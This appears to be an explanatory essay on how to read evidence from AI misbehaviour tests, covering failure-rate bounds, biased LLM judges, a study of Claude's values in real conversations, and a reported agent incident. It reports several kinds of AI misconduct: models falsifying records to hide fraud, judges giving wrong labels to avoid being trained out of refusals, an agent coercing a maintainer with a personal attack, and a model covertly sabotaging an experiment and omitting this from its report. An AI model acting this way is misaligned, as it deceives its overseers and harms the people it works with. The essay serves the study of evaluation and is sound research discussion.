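An agent that fails about 3% of the time would still pass all 100 test runs about one time in 20. A clean record over 100 runs therefore cannot rule out failure rates up to about 3% with 95% confidence. If users put an agent with a 3% failure rate in the same situation 1,000 times a day, it would misbehave about 30 times.

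For larger numbers of runs, the limit is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a company's founder asks an agent to help him hide a suspicious payment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not tamper with the records in any of 20 runs, but the limit for 20 runs is about 14%, so its true rate of tampering could still be more than one in ten.

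A single run is even weaker evidence. GPT-5.5 altered or created misleading records in 13 of 20 runs of the same scenario. In one run, it disobeyed the founder's instructions and warned the investors. Someone who saw only one transcript could have concluded that the model was complicit in fraud or that it was a whistleblower, depending on the run.

### When the judge has a preference

The LLM judges that classify the runs can also introduce errors. Lynch and colleagues found that a judge's labels can depend on what the labels will be used for. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

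When Claude Mythos Preview was told in the prompt that developers would use "no" labels to train models out of such behaviour, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When it was told that they would use "yes" labels instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Both versions of the prompt used the same transcripts, so a general misunderstanding of them cannot explain the change. In some of the written reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal and then chose the wrong label because of its effect on training.

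A stricter definition of following instructions reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose. When judges had an explicit option to decline, several Claude models still gave wrong labels, in up to 26.7% of calls.

Judges from other companies had far lower error rates under the original prompt, between 1.1% and 14.4%. This does not show that they are reliable in general, because Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. GPT-5.5, which counted the sabotage and fraud cases, had an error rate of 11.1%. A developer who checks a judge only on transcripts where it is not biased towards one label could miss this kind of error.

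### Values in real conversations

Records of real use avoid artificial scenarios. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgement more than facts. A Claude model then listed the values each reply expressed, either in words or through its recommendations. For example, if a user complains about their role at work and Claude suggests reshaping it, the reply expresses "personal agency".

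The analysis produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in 3.0% of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

Many values depended on the task. Huang and colleagues measured this by comparing the number of conversations that combined a value and a task, O, with the number expected if the two were unrelated, E:

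residual = (O − E) / √[E × (1 − a) × (1 − b)]

Here a and b are the shares of conversations with that value and that task. Suppose that in 100,000 conversations, users ask for relationship advice in 2,000 and Claude expresses "healthy boundaries" in 500. Chance alone would produce about 10 conversations with both. If there are 60, the residual is 16, far above the 2 or so that chance would normally produce. A large residual shows that the value and the task are linked, but the behaviour can still be rare. In this example, Claude expresses the value in only 3% of conversations about relationships.

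Huang and colleagues did not ask Claude what it valued, so their study does not test a self-report against these records. But the results show why a general questionnaire might miss much of what matters, since three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations and many were specific to one kind of request.

The list of values also depends on what Claude's users asked for. The sample came from a chat service, so it is weak evidence about agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values and had also written the replies in 91% of the sampled conversations, so it may have overlooked some values in its own replies.

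A sample of this size could contain very rare behaviour, but false alarms could make it hard to identify. If something happens once in 100,000 conversations, about three of the 308,210 should contain it. Human reviewers found the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, which is good enough for common values, but an error rate of 1.2% would mean mistakes in about 3,700 conversations. If one in a hundred of those mistakes looked like the rare behaviour, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about 12 to one. Careless answers cause the same problem in polls about political violence.

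### An incident without a denominator

Huang and colleagues knew how many conversations they had searched, but reports of incidents usually lack such a figure. In a 2026 case that Lynch and colleagues mention, an autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

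The incident shows that an agent in real use can try to coerce someone who gets in its way, which is evidence against dismissing all such behaviour as a product of artificial tests. It does not show how strong the tendency is, because nobody knows how many agents had their work rejected and did nothing. One attack would be a rate of 1% if there were 100 comparable rejections, but 0.0001% if there were a million.

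Even if the number of rejections were known, one event would leave the rate very uncertain. If such events occur at random, observing one is compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6. With 10,000 rejections, the rate could be anywhere between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. Some attacks may also go unreported.

The scaffold, the instructions from the agent's owner and the earlier messages may all have contributed to an incident, along with the language model. Researchers could rerun the agent many times from the same starting point, changing one of these factors at a time, and measure how often the behaviour recurs. However, the agent might recognise the reconstruction as a test.

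### How developers use tests and statements

In its publications, Anthropic gives most weight to behaviour. With the Claude 4 family, it began assessing models' behaviour during training, and it changed its safety training after the blackmail results. It judged the changes using honeypots, a broader automated assessment and tests of whether models follow its written principles. *Teaching Claude why* does not cite Claude's predictions of its own behaviour as evidence that the training worked.

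In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their strongest alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about the limitations of its own models. Outside testing makes it less likely that a model is assessed on scenarios it was trained on, though the model can still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

Models' statements influence how developers interpret the tests. When Haiku 4.5 said it was being tested, Anthropic treated this as a reason to distrust its good behaviour. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test, but they did not take this as proof that it didn't suspect one. They also read models' written reasoning for signs that a model understood the harm, while warning that such reasoning may not reflect why it acted.

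In the sabotage case, Gemini's reasoning included the statement that it should intervene "subtly". It then replaced the file and left this out of its report. The statement is credible because it matches what the model did. A statement that a model would never sabotage an experiment has no such support until the model has had the opportunity to do so.

In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic acknowledges that its behavioural audits are also not yet sufficient to rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.
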